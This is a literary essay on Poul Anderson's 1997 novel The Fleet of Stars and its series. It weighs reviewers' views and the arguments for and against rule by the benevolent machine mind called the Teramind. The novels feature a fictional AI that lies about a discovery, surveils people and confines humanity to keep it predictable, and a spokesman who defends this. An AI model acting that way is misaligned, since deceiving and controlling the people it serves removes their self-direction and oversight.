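# Poul Anderson's The Fleet of Stars (1997): the Teramind and human independence from a superior machine mind

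## The novel and the world it is set in

*The Fleet of Stars* is a 1997 science fiction novel by the American writer Poul Anderson. It is set more than a thousand years from now, when conscious machines look after the people of Earth, the Moon and Mars, most of whom live in peace and comfort. The highest of the machine minds has invented a great discovery in deep space, which the machines appear to be keeping secret. It wants people to spend their lives at home absorbed in the discovery and never travel to the stars, beyond the machines' control. A copy of a man who died before any human left for another star helps expose the deception.

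Anderson (1926–2001) had a degree in physics and wrote about 85 novels and hundreds of stories, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Anderson, Poul*. He won seven Hugo and three Nebula awards, the best-known prizes in science fiction, all for works shorter than a novel.

### Publication and the earlier books

Tor Books published the novel in March 1997, after *Harvest of Stars* (1993), *The Stars Are Also Fire* (1994) and *Harvest the Fire* (1995). Anderson had not planned a four-book series. In *Poul Anderson* (1997), an interview Locus printed the month after publication, he said that while writing the first book he noticed that "certain implications had barely been touched on". He pointed to two revolutions already under way, in cybernetics and biology, and to an idea, not original with him, that a machine program might come to hold at least the basic aspects of a human personality.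 Anderson called such a copy of a person running in a machine a *download*, though many writers now call it an "upload".

Rule by machines has only a small place in the first book, *Harvest of Stars*, whose oppressors are human. The Publishers Weekly review describes a North America dominated by a police state under a movement called Avantism, and space dominated by a corporation devoted to individual freedom. Advanced artificial intelligence rises on Earth around the time the heroes leave it (Kirkus Reviews, 1993). Machines govern by the second novel, *The Stars Are Also Fire*, and the Publishers Weekly review identifies its main question as whether a peaceful life under benign, superintelligent rulers is a utopia or a comfortable slavery. *The Fleet of Stars* returns to that question in a story set some centuries later.

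### The future history before the novel

Anson Guthrie founded Fireball Enterprises, which made reaching space cheap enough for people to settle the Moon. Women could not carry a pregnancy to term in the Moon's weak gravity, so genetic engineers produced the Lunarians, humans altered to live and bear children there. *HARVEST OF STARS* (2026), a post on the chapter-by-chapter blog Poul Anderson Appreciation, outlines what followed. The Lunarians won independence from the World Federation and spread to Mars, the asteroids and the outer moons. Guthrie died, but a download of him went on running Fireball. After Fireball and a Lunarian lord fought a war against the Federation, the download led a party of dissidents to the Alpha Centauri system. The Lunarians among them settled its asteroids, while the Terrans, people without the Lunarian alterations, settled Demeter, a planet due to collide with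 another in about a thousand years.

Back on Earth, people developed conscious artificial intelligence, which then developed itself further. Anderson calls a conscious artificial intelligence a *sophotect*, and uses *robot* for a machine that only runs a program. In a scene from chapter 14 of *The Fleet of Stars*, quoted in Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Multiverses* (2026), a young man watches a robot pet shaped like an insect and reflects that its algorithms must be able to learn and to respond flexibly. If it also had "a nonalgorithmic, quantum element", it would technically be a sophotect, even though a thing of its size could be no smarter than a dog. A sophotect is therefore defined by consciousness rather than intelligence. *Multiverses* finds this unsatisfactory as an account of consciousness, since "nonalgorithmic" only describes what the element is not, and many quantum processes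 presumably involve no awareness. But Anderson only needs the reader to accept that the minds governing the Solar System are really minds, with purposes of their own.

The *cybercosm* is the linked system of these minds, and in effect it governs Earth, the Moon and Mars. It can also absorb human beings. The post *poul anderson* (2017), by kirkwood40 on another blog, describes a network that stores self-aware digital versions of people, who become part of it. The cybercosm's highest mind is the *Teramind*, which humans cannot understand. No character can simply argue with it face to face, so Anderson has a *synnoiont* speak for it. A synnoiont is a human being who can join minds with the cybercosm and who represents it among other people.

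An episode from the earlier books helps explain the suspicions in the last one. In *The Stars Are Also Fire*, the cybercosm has helped keep an astronomical discovery secret for centuries, according to the Kirkus Reviews review, and a Lunarian leader believes that revealing it will bring the Lunarians independence. The discovery is Proserpina, a large, dense asteroid far beyond the planets, on an orbit of two million years. Lunarians who rejected the machines' civilization settled there. Proserpina's iron core made it a source of industrial wealth, but its people could not make the antimatter they needed for energy, and in *Harvest the Fire* Lunarians conspire to hijack a shipment of it from the Federation. When the Proserpinans of the last novel accuse the cybercosm of hiding a second discovery, they have good reason to think it capable of that, but they are wrong to assume that the secrecy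 must again conceal something real.

Terrans also reached three more distant planets, Amaterasu, Isis and Hestia. On each of them a *Life Mother*, a mind of human origin housed in a machine, guides the living environment as it spreads over the planet. She can also grow a new organic body for a download, so that a person who has crossed space as a program can live physically again on arrival. The colonists of Amaterasu have bodies, as *A Summary Of Part Of A Complicated History* (Poul Anderson Appreciation, 2026) makes clear, and so does the Guthrie who lives among them when the story starts. Open Road Media, the book's current publisher, wrongly describes the colonists as living "not as physical beings but as downloaded consciousness". The error matters because it makes them seem very like the machines they have escaped.

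Reviews of the novel may also mislead readers about its dates. Chris Hibbert's review, *The Fleet of Stars* (1998), in the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, put the action half a century after the end of *Harvest of Stars*. That cannot be right, because by chapter 3 the collision has made Demeter uninhabitable, a thousand years after its settlement. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *The Fleet Of Stars II* (2012) describes the scene in which Guthrie passes the wreck, still molten and throwing up geysers of fire the size of mountains. His voyage to the Solar System alone takes more than fifty years. Varga (1994), in *The Stars Are Also Fire* in the same newsletter, noted that the second novel covers 500 years. Hibbert also placed *The Boat of a Million Years*, Anderson's 1989 novel about a group of immortals, in the same universe, but the SF Encyclopedia treats that book as a separate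 work and limits the series to four titles.

### The situation when the novel opens

The political order of the inner Solar System is now called the *Synesis*, and the cybercosm guides it. Reviewers differed in how harshly they described this arrangement. Publishers Weekly called it "a benign despotism", while Hibbert saw a static, quietly managed society whose general population seemed satisfied.

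Anderson describes everyday life in this society in some detail. Robots run the industries of Australia and New Zealand, among nature reserves and recreational parks, and people can draw a citizen's credit. Vernal, a republic in North America, has villages and lone houses scattered through woodland that stretches from the Rockies to the Alleghenies. Its Foresters hunt, fish, elect their own magistrates and keep up old folkways. They also have to look after the trees; if they did not, robots and sophotects would take their place. In the Pacific, the Lahui Kuikawa, a people made up of humans and intelligent seals, live partly on floating towns. There are many such different ways of life under the Synesis, and many characters enjoy the variety.

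The Lunarians fit in less well. None remain on the Moon, where Terrans had come to outnumber them. A number live on Mars, some of them in armed resistance. Poul Anderson Appreciation quotes a description of corpses among burnt-out wrecks after a guerrilla attack there. According to Publishers Weekly, rumours of the machines' secret set off nearly thirty years of increasingly violent fighting.

The rumours concern the *solar lens*. The Sun's gravity bends light from very distant objects and focuses it far beyond the planets, much as a glass lens would. Instruments at the focus can pick up detail that no ordinary telescope could. According to Kirkus Reviews (1997), rumour has it that the Teramind has used the lens to make a spectacular discovery, suppressed it, and sabotaged the Proserpinans' attempts to set up a lens of their own. The cybercosm denies hiding anything. According to Hibbert,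 it maintains that it is still studying the observations and will present them calmly once it understands them.

Proserpina's Lunarians send a message to their relatives at Alpha Centauri, who pass part of it on to Amaterasu. This persuades Guthrie that someone should go and look. He stays behind in his living body and sends a download of himself. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Guthrie's Journey* (2026), the download spends thirty years travelling to Alpha Centauri and thirty more to the outer Solar System. It is switched off while it travels. The Proserpinans who meet the download were born after it set out, and it comments on how long their people have been waiting.

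Guthrie is missing from the book for a long stretch in the middle, between his stop at Alpha Centauri in chapter 3 and his waking in chapter 17. Anderson uses the chapters between to introduce the people of the inner Solar System, three of whom matter for the argument:

- Fenn is a young former policeman who joins the Lahui Kuikawa in a plan to make one of the moons of Mars habitable.
- Kinna, who becomes his fiancée, was born on Mars, loves it as it is and still wants to see it terraformed, or given an environment like Earth's. She dies in a gunfight there.
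- Chuan is a synnoiont who tries to manage the conflict on Mars for the cybercosm, and he gives Fenn the false account of what the lens has found.

Guthrie is old and sceptical, and he does not believe the account when it reaches him. He finds out whether it is true by raiding the instruments at the focus.

### Reception

Reviewers disagreed about the book's quality. Kirkus Reviews thought "plot" too definite a word for its events and called the novel "Flabby and meandering", an average part of a very disappointing series. The magazine had disliked the series from the start, finding *Harvest of Stars* ponderous and bloated four years earlier, so its verdict reflects its opinion of the whole series as much as of the last volume.

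Publishers Weekly was more favorable, with reservations. Its reviewer supposed that most readers had already made up their minds about Anderson's dialogue, heavy description and libertarian politics, and promised those who liked them an exciting end to an ambitious saga. Hibbert liked the book more. He missed some of the scope and grandeur of the earlier books, but he ranked this one with Anderson's best and thought it quite worthy of a Prometheus, the Libertarian Futurist Society's award for libertarian fiction.

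Hibbert, writing for readers with a stake in the theme, did not think Anderson had set out to write an explicitly libertarian novel. He thought a reader had to go through the plots and subplots to find the libertarian strains. The Publishers Weekly reviewer treated them as obvious, listing a "libertarian political agenda" among Anderson's familiar idiosyncrasies. Both descriptions are partly right. Most of the characters Hibbert discusses want either to be left alone by governments or to get free of a particular one, but these wishes come from their circumstances. The Lunarians, for example, have already lost the Moon and fear losing Mars in the same way.

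The SF Encyclopedia judges the four books together, without assessing *The Fleet of Stars* separately. It describes them as Anderson's last major enterprise and a kind of summation, in which he seems to have decided to tell every sort of story he was capable of. It also finds in them an "oddly resentful sense of disenchantment", which it considers fairly typical of writers at the end of the twentieth century.

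The novel was nominated for the libertarian Prometheus Award for best novel in 1998, according to Risingshadow's *The Fleet of Stars*. Author Wars' *The Fleet of Stars* also lists a Locus Poll nomination for best science fiction novel. *The Stars Are Also Fire*, another novel in the series, won the Prometheus in 1995.

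## The case for machine guardianship

Anderson gave the machines a serious case. Gary McGath (1994), reviewing *The Stars Are Also Fire* for the New England Science Fiction Association, observed that the novel sets liberty against total control at its best. In McGath's description, the Teramind abhors violence, seeks the good of humanity and lets people feel free, but forbids any venture that would put them beyond its reach. Grossberg and Varga (2019), in *Space exploration, A.I. and freedom*, found humane intentions on both sides of the same novel's conflict and called the cybercosm's agent "surprisingly benevolent".

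That agent is Venator, who makes much of the case in the second and third novels. In *The Stars Are Also Fire* he is a man with a computer link to the machines, and he hunts the people who are trying to uncover the secret of Proserpina. In *Harvest the Fire* he is a download that the cybercosm has absorbed and revives for one more investigation. Chuan, the synnoiont, takes over as spokesman in *The Fleet of Stars*. Anderson often reveals Venator's thoughts, so readers can compare what he believes with what he tells his opponents.

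### What the Teramind is

Reviewers have used the name "Teramind" in two ways. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Harvest the Fire*, applied it to the whole "vast, imponderable aggregate" of artificial intelligences, and the book's publisher, Open Road Media, also described the Teramind as a network. But in its review of *The Fleet of Stars*, Kirkus called the aggregate the cybercosm and the Teramind its "ultimate manifestation". McGath likewise distinguished the network of individually sentient machines from the nearly godlike intelligence that arises out of them.

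According to kirkwood40's *Derring-Do on the Moon and Beyond* (2017), the lesser sophotects use robotic extensions of themselves to do the work that people no longer want. In chapter 1 of *Harvest the Fire*, Venator gets his briefing by conversing with one "aspect" of the central intelligence. A synnoiont such as Chuan remains recognisably human despite the link with the machines. When Kinna asks him awkward questions, she can see the sadness in his face and shoulders (*The Fleet of Stars*, chapter 12).

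The "nonalgorithmic, quantum element" that makes a machine conscious is some process that does not follow a fixed step-by-step procedure. Learning and flexible response do not require it, since Fenn takes for granted in chapter 14 of *The Fleet of Stars* that ordinary algorithms can produce both.

Robots without the element are safe because of how people build them. In chapter 18, one robot's software keeps it from obeying any order with a reasonable probability of endangering others, and trying to alter the software will burn the robot out. Chuan instead argues for trusting the higher machine minds by appealing to what they have achieved and what they want.

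### The evils the machines have ended

In chapter 3 of *Harvest the Fire*, Venator asks himself who in their right mind would want the old evils back. His list, as set out by Poul Anderson Appreciation, includes war, poverty, rampant crime, disease, famine, runaway population growth, mass lunacy, private misery, death in less than a hundred years, and having to work however nasty or deadening the job. He presumably means this, since these are his private thoughts. In chapter 20 of *The Fleet of Stars*, Chuan gives a shorter list of ancient horrors that the Synesis prevents: famine, servitude and unfree speech.

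Some details in the novels support these claims. When Jesse Nicol, the pilot and frustrated poet at the center of *Harvest the Fire*, compares his guilt to a cancer, Anderson calls the word an archaic symbol (chapter 9). Other details are less favorable. In chapter 4, Nicol considers moving to the Moon and realizes he would need a paid job there, because his citizen's credit alone would leave him in poverty. Poul Anderson Appreciation (2015) takes this as evidence that the economy is not really "postcapitalist", the novel's term for it elsewhere. Nicol's position is much better than the forced drudgery Venator has in mind, but poverty has not quite disappeared.

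Free speech has limits too. The Peace Authority can spy on citizens through machines called maintainors, which are everywhere. In chapter 1 of *Harvest the Fire*, an aspect of the central intelligence is tempted to seize Lirion, a Lunarian visiting from Proserpina, and take what he knows directly from his brain, "legality or no". It holds back because Lirion might kill himself first and nobody can tell what his disappearance would set off. Venator adds that Lirion may lead them to the rest of the conspiracy. The blogger considers this enough to identify the cybercosm as the villain. That may be too strong, but neither the intelligence nor Venator gives the law as a reason for leaving Lirion alone.

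War is on Venator's list but not on Chuan's. In the same chapter as Chuan's list, Anderson describes the dead after a guerrilla attack on Mars.

The blogger does not want any of these evils to return, but objects to what was lost in ending them. In chapter 1 of *Harvest the Fire*, the central intelligence tells Venator that "our great peace" is once more under threat. It is pleased that the little hostility left on Earth is badly informed, badly organized and without resources. To the blogger, this is managed passivity, and Anderson encourages readers to mistake passivity for the only alternative to violence. A society could end war and become livelier and more argumentative as a result.

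The blogger also argues that people could already abolish famine if they had the collective will, and that they would lose their agency if a stronger power did it for them. A defender of the machines could reply that people have lacked the will for a very long time, and that the hungry might not mind who feeds them. But this reply only justifies letting the machines end famine, not letting them decide where people may live.

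### Shared resources and the antimatter dispute

Chuan's side replies, in Hibbert's summary, that the cybercosm's restrictions are necessary if very different communities are to live together in peace without outgrowing the available resources. Lunarians, for example, are better suited to small, widely separated groups than to large societies in which strangers need rules and governments. The Keiki Moana, the intelligent seals of the Pacific, have begun to feel hemmed in by the cybercosm's boundaries. Somebody has to settle the competing claims, and a machine that needs neither land nor fish might do it more fairly than any of the claimants.

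The Lunarians have reason to doubt that fairness. The Federation, the political order before the Synesis, moved an abandoned space colony into lunar orbit, where Terran women could give birth. After that, Terrans came to outnumber Lunarians on the Moon.

The argument from resources also doesn't apply to people who want to leave. Proserpina's colonists mine comets far beyond the planets, and settlers at another star would take nothing from Earth. If crowding were the machines' main concern, they ought to welcome emigration.

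An argument between Venator and Lirion over antimatter in chapter 3 of *Harvest the Fire* tests this point. Automatic installations on and orbiting Mercury once made antimatter by concentrating sunlight until it created particles, which magnetic fields sorted. The Federation stopped production because it had stockpiled enough for any contingency it could foresee. The Proserpinans' supply is running low, and they need energy to hollow out living space in their asteroid's iron core. One large consignment would let them build a fusion-powered factory and make the rest of their antimatter themselves.

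Venator, representing the Federation, asks whether the Lunarians think it owes them anything, since they went to live at the edge of deep space to escape its civilization. He asks sarcastically whether they have now decided that altruism is a virtue. Rather than plead scarcity, he says that they loathe the Federation, have nothing it needs in exchange, and in any case are "not dying of hunger or cold".

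Poul Anderson Appreciation (2026) finds these replies appalling, because the Federation has enough to give and whether the recipients like it is beside the point. The blog adds that in the next novel Chuan compares the machine mind with Jesus and the Buddha, who would hardly have sneered at altruism. Venator's denial of a debt is more defensible, since people who leave a society do not usually keep a claim on its stores. But a guardian that claims to seek the good of all humanity needs a better reason for refusing something it can easily spare.

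In return, Lirion says, the Federation would gain a new and strange society that could shake it out of its stagnation. Venator's unspoken response is "Yes...that is exactly what we fear," so the refusal has little to do with resources.

### The claim that machine minds are pure

Chuan makes his most ambitious claim in chapter 26 of *The Fleet of Stars*, when he tells Fenn that "the highly evolved sophotectic mind is pure mind". He says it has drives, desires, emotions and even a spiritual life, none of which expresses or replaces instinct, and that it seeks goodness, truth and beauty. According to Chuan, the machine has in reality what philosophers and prophets such as Plato, Jesus and the Buddha spoke of, which for them "was only words and wistfulness".

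People have always had reason to fear absolute rulers, because rulers are greedy, frightened or vain, and favor their own children. Humans evolved these tendencies. A mind that did not evolve as an animal need not have them, so the usual reasons for dividing and limiting power might not apply to it.

Poul Anderson Appreciation replies that Chuan's three examples do not belong together, because the Buddha taught meditation, Plato analyzed concepts, and Jesus preached that the kingdom of God was at hand. The blog also rejects Chuan's division between an inner world of spirit, supposedly the home of goodness and truth, and an outer world of matter. Truth depends partly on what the outer world is like, and a conscious mind is itself made of matter.

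Lirion has already heard a version of Chuan's claim from Venator. When he complains that without more energy his people will be imprisoned in sameness, Venator asks whether they have "no inner resources". Lirion answers that abstractions and mental constructs may satisfy a machine but are not for living creatures. The blogger thinks Lirion concedes too much, since living creatures also do mathematics. Still, Lirion recognizes that the cybercosm is recommending its own way of life to beings with different needs.

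Chuan's reasoning has another gap. Freedom from instinct may protect a mind from greed, but it does not give it any attachment to people. People look after their young, their friends and sometimes strangers partly because of the same instincts that make them jealous and afraid. A mind drawn only to truth and beauty might find people charming, or it might see them only as an obstacle. When Lirion says in chapter 3 of *Harvest the Fire* that the cybercosm has its own ends, "which are not remotely human", Venator silently agrees: "How could they be?" If freedom from instinct also makes a mind's aims less human, it is a poor reason to let that mind decide what human lives should be like.

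Chuan's own conduct also weakens the claim, because he praises the machine's love of truth in the same conversation where he lies to Fenn about what the solar lens has found.

### The contented majority

Even an alien guardian might be acceptable if the people in its care were happy, and most of them seem to be. Hibbert thought the general population was satisfied. McGath noted that even the two people who try to expose the secret in *The Stars Are Also Fire* were reasonably satisfied with the system until it began to hunt them for making legal inquiries.

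Nicol is a better witness, because he ends up helping the Lunarians steal the antimatter. In a passage quoted in Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Harvest The Fire II* (2012), he admits that most people have contentment, peace and prosperity, and adventure and achievement too. He says that their mountains, boats and young sweethearts may be old in history, but each generation finds them new. "Not for me", he adds, and he attributes this to his own "irrational, inchoate yearnings", though he also thinks the system has failed him.

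The discontented have more in common than unusual temperaments. In chapter 3 of *Harvest the Fire*, Venator identifies the troublemakers as the *metamorphs*, people descended from genetically altered ancestors, together with a few unaltered supporters. He considers the Lunarians the worst of them. *The Stars Are Also Fire* describes several other kinds of metamorph. Engineers bred Titans as infantry, Chemos to withstand radiation and pollution, and Drylanders to store water in their bodies and live in deserts. A peaceful, clean and carefully managed Earth has little use for a soldier's strength or a resistance to poison, so such people are probably less comfortable there than everyone else.

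Poul Anderson Appreciation concludes that a guardian concerned with everyone's interests would find out what the malcontents wanted to do and help them do it. Most people's contentment is a good reason to leave their way of life alone, but it doesn't justify keeping the others at home. Helping the malcontents need not disturb the majority, since Nicol could have his dangers on Proserpina while other people kept their boats and mountains.

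### The machines' long-range aims

Why, then, would the cybercosm want to keep them? The fullest statement of its aims comes near the end of *The Stars Are Also Fire*, written three years before *The Fleet of Stars*. Poul Anderson Appreciation (2015) summarises the plan. Sophotects can reproduce using any kind of matter and do not need planets, so they will spread from galaxy to galaxy at less than the speed of light. They mean to outlast the universe as people know it, whichever way it ends:

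- If the universe goes on expanding and runs down, they will live on the energy released as black holes and particles disintegrate.
- If it collapses, they will think faster and faster as the end approaches. If each thought takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of thoughts fits into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

Free humans and downloads would instead use nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, to fill the universe with organic life, which would probably end when the last star died. The cybercosm judges that this life would make the universe unpredictable and might ruin the machines' chance of surviving.

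The machines are also losing interest in the outside world. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation (2017), they find that every new phenomenon fits their Theory of Everything, a complete account of the laws of physics, and turn inward. Anderson did not think all machine minds must turn inward. In *Genesis* (2000), a later novel outside the series, they remain fascinated by real stars and planets as well as by their own creations.

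It is odd for a mind to plan to spread through the universe yet find nothing in it worth looking at, unless the machines want the galaxies only for safety and energy. Together, the two aims would also help explain the fear of free people. Once physics holds no surprises, living things are the main source of surprise left, and surprise is what Venator fears from a new society. This reading is an inference from passages in different books, as is the blogger's view that the cybercosm's cosmic plans require it to predict, if not control, everything that organic minds do.

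In chapter 1 of *Harvest the Fire*, the cybercosm also has the more immediate worry that Proserpina's success has shown the Lunarians still living near the Sun that their "old wild ways" are alive and free. Any government with restless subjects could have the same worry, whatever it believed about the end of the universe.

### Whether cooperation was possible

In August 2012, writing about *The Stars Are Also Fire*, the blogger at Poul Anderson Appreciation asked why both futures could not happen. The blogger suggested that the machines could work with organic life and accept some uncertainty, so perhaps the conflict was contrived. In April 2026, rereading *Harvest the Fire*, the same blogger again wondered whether Anderson had created "an artificial conflict for the sake of the narrative". In the blogger's view, it would be sensible to talk to the cybercosm and cooperate with it, but the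 cybercosm does not allow that. Another writer might have imagined people and machines working together on a cosmic scale.

The scene between Venator and Lirion partly answers this complaint. Lirion offers the Federation the company of a new society in exchange for energy for his people. Venator understands the offer, but the benefit Lirion promises is what he fears. So Anderson did consider cooperation, and he gave the machines' representative a reason to refuse it. But Lirion is bargaining over one shipment and does not offer to join in the machines' larger plans, and the blogger is right that Anderson needed to explain more clearly why Venator is afraid.

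A defender of the Teramind could argue that a being that hopes to live forever has to take small risks much more seriously than people who expect to live for a century or two. If free people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the Teramind in each million years, it would have less than a 40 percent chance of surviving a billion years and almost no chance of surviving ten billion.

But this reasoning no longer justifies keeping anyone in the inner Solar System. By the time of *The Fleet of Stars*, people are living around several other stars, where the Teramind cannot govern them. They can already cross space as downloads and grow new bodies when they arrive. Confining the people who remain might reduce the number of free people in the distant future, but it cannot make the universe predictable again. The Teramind has also given the people outside its control a reason to distrust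 it.

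## The case for living outside the machines' care

Fenn, the Lunarians and Jesse Nicol want to escape the cybercosm because they believe that a safe life arranged by a superior mind lacks self-direction, and that comfort doesn't make up for the loss. The blogger at Poul Anderson Appreciation also prefers diversity and self-determination, even when dangerous, to comfortable conformity. The characters' reasons differ, however, and some are better than others.

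### Fenn

In chapter 15 of *The Fleet of Stars*, Fenn goes to Walvis Bay to win support for making the Martian moon Deimos habitable. He talks with Maherero, a high councillor of the Southern Coagency, while dancers perform for them. The lead dancer listens in and fits the dance to the conversation. When Fenn says that "Nobody can forecast the future" and that anyone unwilling to meet it "should get out of the way of those who are", the music and dancing stop. Then Maherero laughs and accepts the deal. Poul Anderson Appreciation suggests that the remark may sum up Anderson's whole philosophy.

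Fenn is trying to close a deal with another human being, but his remark also applies to the cybercosm. If nobody can forecast the future, a guardian can't know that the life it has arranged will remain the best one available, so it would be prudent to let some people try others. Still, Fenn can't forecast the results of his own project either, so uncertainty is also a reason for caution. His advice to get out of the way is hard on people who like things as they are, such as the Lunarians, who had to make way when Terrans came to outnumber them on the Moon.

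In chapter 18, Fenn is in space, where he wants to be, but he keeps remembering the seas of Earth, the wind in a sail and the tiller under his hand. He decides that "the only meaning the universe has comes from whatever is alive". The blogger takes this to mean whatever is *consciously* alive, reasoning that only a conscious being can enjoy or value anything.

On that reading, Fenn has given no reason to prefer people to sophotects, which are also conscious. If he means that only flesh and blood count, he rules out the Teramind but also the download of Guthrie, who becomes his ally. His memories suggest a more modest point, that much of what he values comes from having a body and steering his own boat. He would lose some of that if a wiser mind steered for him, even if it could steer better.

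### The Lunarians

Genetic engineering made the Lunarians different, and they want to live in ways that suit those differences. According to McGath, the secret the heroes of *The Stars Are Also Fire* seek may be the Lunarians' last chance to avoid assimilation and possibly extinction. More comfort would not help them avoid either, and might speed up assimilation.

The Lunarians are claiming freedom as a people, which may not give each person much freedom. Lords have traditionally led them, and the secret society behind the antimatter theft is ruthless. In chapter 9 of *Harvest the Fire*, Nicol can hope to get his pay "in money, not a bullet or a knife thrust" because his Lunarian lover Falaire is fond of him. An ordinary Lunarian on Proserpina might have less say over her own life than one of the Foresters of Vernal, who elect their magistrates.

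Anderson knew of a historical society with a similar problem, the medieval Icelandic republic. He described it in *Freedom in the Future*, an interview with Poole and Scott for the libertarian magazine Reason in about 1974. Norwegians founded the republic after a king brought all of Norway under his rule. Its assemblies changed the law and judged cases, but it had no executive, so a man who won his case had to collect the fine himself, and he couldn't if his opponent was stronger. Over the centuries, weaker people put themselves under the protection of powerful men, and the great families' feuds grew worse. Finally one faction sought the help of the king of Norway, and Iceland lost its independence.

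Anderson called anarchism "a nice idea as long as only nice people are involved". He said this some twenty years before he published the Lunarian novels, but small, quarrelsome communities under powerful lords would face the same danger. The Proserpinans may well come to harm, which would justify warning them but hardly justify keeping the rest of their people near the Sun.

### Nicol

Nicol's complaint is about art. In chapter 4 of *Harvest the Fire*, while staying on one of the Lahui Kuikawa's floating towns, he asks what sense there is in imitating the *Odyssey*, *Trojan Women*, *Hamlet*, *The Waste Land* or *Elegy at Jupiter*. (Anderson invented the last as a classic from the centuries between the reader's time and Nicol's.) Nicol says their authors wrote in the language of people with gods, or of people who had lost their gods "but were gaining a universe". He says that for centuries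 since, writers, composers, artists and even scientists have only produced variations on old themes.

Anderson held a similar view of literature. In *A Fourth of July treat*, a speech to a science fiction convention, he said that a literature which turns its back on the outside world usually degenerates into "mechanical, sterile self-imitation" (Anderson, 1978). Nicol's contemporaries have less of an outside world to turn to, because the machines have a complete physics and people manage what is left of the wild. In chapter 2, Nicol thinks about eagles and tigers living on narrow ranges under strict protection, and feels that they are not what their natures meant them to be. Poul Anderson Appreciation objects that nature does not mean an animal to be anything, and that protection is better than extinction. This is a fair answer about tigers, but Nicol, unlike a tiger, can say whether he would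 rather take his chances, and he says that he would.

Nicol's diagnosis is still doubtful. *Hamlet* reworks an old story and *The Waste Land* is full of quotations, so old material cannot be the whole problem. Nicol seems to see this by the end of the book. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation, he reflects that Homer celebrated a bygone age, Shakespeare wrote about Cleopatra and Macbeth, and Kipling told of India. He hopes to become the bard of Proserpina in the same way. Perhaps he only needed a subject and, in his frustration, was too quick to blame his society.

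The Lunarians also try to sway him. Falaire strengthens his motivation with a "dreambox" that immerses him in a simulation of Proserpina. As Kirkus Reviews recounts, the conspirators fake a death so that he believes he has killed a man and has to help them. He learns of the trick before he makes his final choice, but he still supports the Lunarians against Venator. By then they have treated him worse than the cybercosm has, which makes his support for their cause fairly convincing.

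### What Anderson said in his own name

Anderson warned readers not to take his characters' speeches for his own views. In *Thoughts On the Awards* (Anderson, 1983), a letter to the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, he called himself "a storyteller, not a preacher" and was puzzled that people so often read his story "No Truce with Kings" as a libertarian tract. Some of its characters do speak out against planned societies, but the society they prefer is feudal.

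Anderson was more direct in the 1997 Locus interview, where he consciously placed himself in the tradition of the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein on the value of the individual. He said his view was partly emotional, "a libertarian predilection, a prejudice in favor of individual freedom", and partly an intellectual distrust of "large, encompassing systems", based on the historical record and on theory, including chaos theory.

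Chaos theory studies systems in which tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome. Anderson did not explain how it supported his distrust, but the argument presumably concerns prediction. Suppose the error in a forecast of a society doubles every month. A planner whose measurements are a thousand times more accurate than a rival's can forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more accurate would add only about twenty months. If societies behave like this, Fenn's remark about the future applies even to the Teramind.

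The argument is strongest against long-range plans. A guardian that constantly watches and corrects doesn't need to see far ahead, just as a sailor can steer without predicting every wave. It might also discourage anything new to make society easier to predict, and Venator's fear of a strange society on Proserpina suggests that the cybercosm does this.

Anderson's objections to real governments don't easily apply to the cybercosm. In the 1978 speech, he listed the American government's wars, taxes and regulations and said, "This might perhaps be bearable if it worked." For most people, the cybercosm's rule does work. In these novels he gave up his easiest argument against central control, that it is incompetent, and had to show what is wrong with it even when it works.

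Anderson also seems to have doubted that most people would mind it. Greg Costikyan, a science fiction writer and game designer, reviewed *Harvest of Stars* in Reason's *Escape from Earth*. In his reading, Anderson liked individual freedom, open skies, wilderness and challenge, but considered these a minority taste and thought most people would probably be happy in a stable, controlled society that did not require them to work. Anderson had told Poole and Scott something similar, wondering how many people would want complete individualism if they had it. He thought the rapid growth of the Society for Creative Anachronism, a medieval re-enactment group, showed that people missed rituals and obligations.

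In the same interview he defined freedom as "being in a cage which reaches further than you want to fly". By this definition, most people under the Synesis are free, but Fenn and Nicol are not. The definition has the awkward consequence that a guardian could make Fenn free either by widening the cage or by getting him to want less.

A better test is Anderson's view, also given to Poole and Scott, that "the right to get the hell out" should rank among people's most fundamental rights. He thought no government should stop anyone from leaving, perhaps not even people under criminal indictment, though nobody else would have to take them in. This right does not depend on how many people want to use it, so the majority's contentment is no reason to deny it. Anderson thought the right to take one's property out of a government's jurisdiction was probably not as fundamental. By his standard, the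 Lunarians were entitled to go to Proserpina, but it is less clear that they were entitled to the Federation's antimatter.

Anderson also once told Poole and Scott that without an interstellar drive, people would increasingly have to find "the frontiers within ourselves", and he saw no reason why they couldn't. Venator suggests much the same when he asks Lirion whether the Proserpinans have no inner resources. But by the 1990s Anderson could offer his characters an alternative, since a download can reach another star without travelling faster than light. Looking inward is no longer a way to make the best of things when people can go.

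### Guthrie and his copies

A download is a program, so a person can have more than one. In *Harvest of Stars* one download of Guthrie runs Fireball, and engineers have prepared a second to travel with a probe to Demeter. The copies share a past up to the moment of copying, and then each has its own experiences. In *The Fleet of Stars* the living Guthrie on Amaterasu makes another.

The journey takes sixty years, so Guthrie sends a download instead of going himself. A living man would have to spend those years awake or ageing aboard ship, whereas the download spends them switched off. The living Guthrie can also stay with his people. The arrangement suits him better than the download, which takes all the risks, but the download presumably remembers deciding to go, so nobody has forced it into the mission.

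The first novel shows how badly things can go for a copied mind. According to Publishers Weekly, the Avantists, who run the North American police state, capture the second Guthrie and use it to issue false orders that could destroy Fireball. The science fiction novelist John C. Wright describes "a duel between a ghost and his own evil doppelganger". The Avantists have altered the copy to serve them, but it has Guthrie's voice and memories, and his followers are used to obeying a voice from a machine.

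Other downloads in the series are just as exposed. Guthrie's granddaughter Dagny Beynac, a political leader on the Moon, lets a download carry on her work after she dies and wants it wiped when the task is finished, but her son only switches it off. Many years later, someone wakes the confused download to answer a question before it is finally allowed to end. In chapter 6 of *Harvest the Fire*, Lirion seizes Venator, who is a brain in a box, while he is spying on the conspirators from a cupboard. Whoever controls a download's hardware has power over it, and may be able to change what it wants as well as what it can do.

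### Life Mothers and the Teramind

Guthrie is an odd champion of human independence. He spends most of the novel as a mind in a machine, and a Life Mother, another mind in a machine, tends the planet he comes from. A reader could fairly ask why people should accept her care if they should refuse that of other superior machines.

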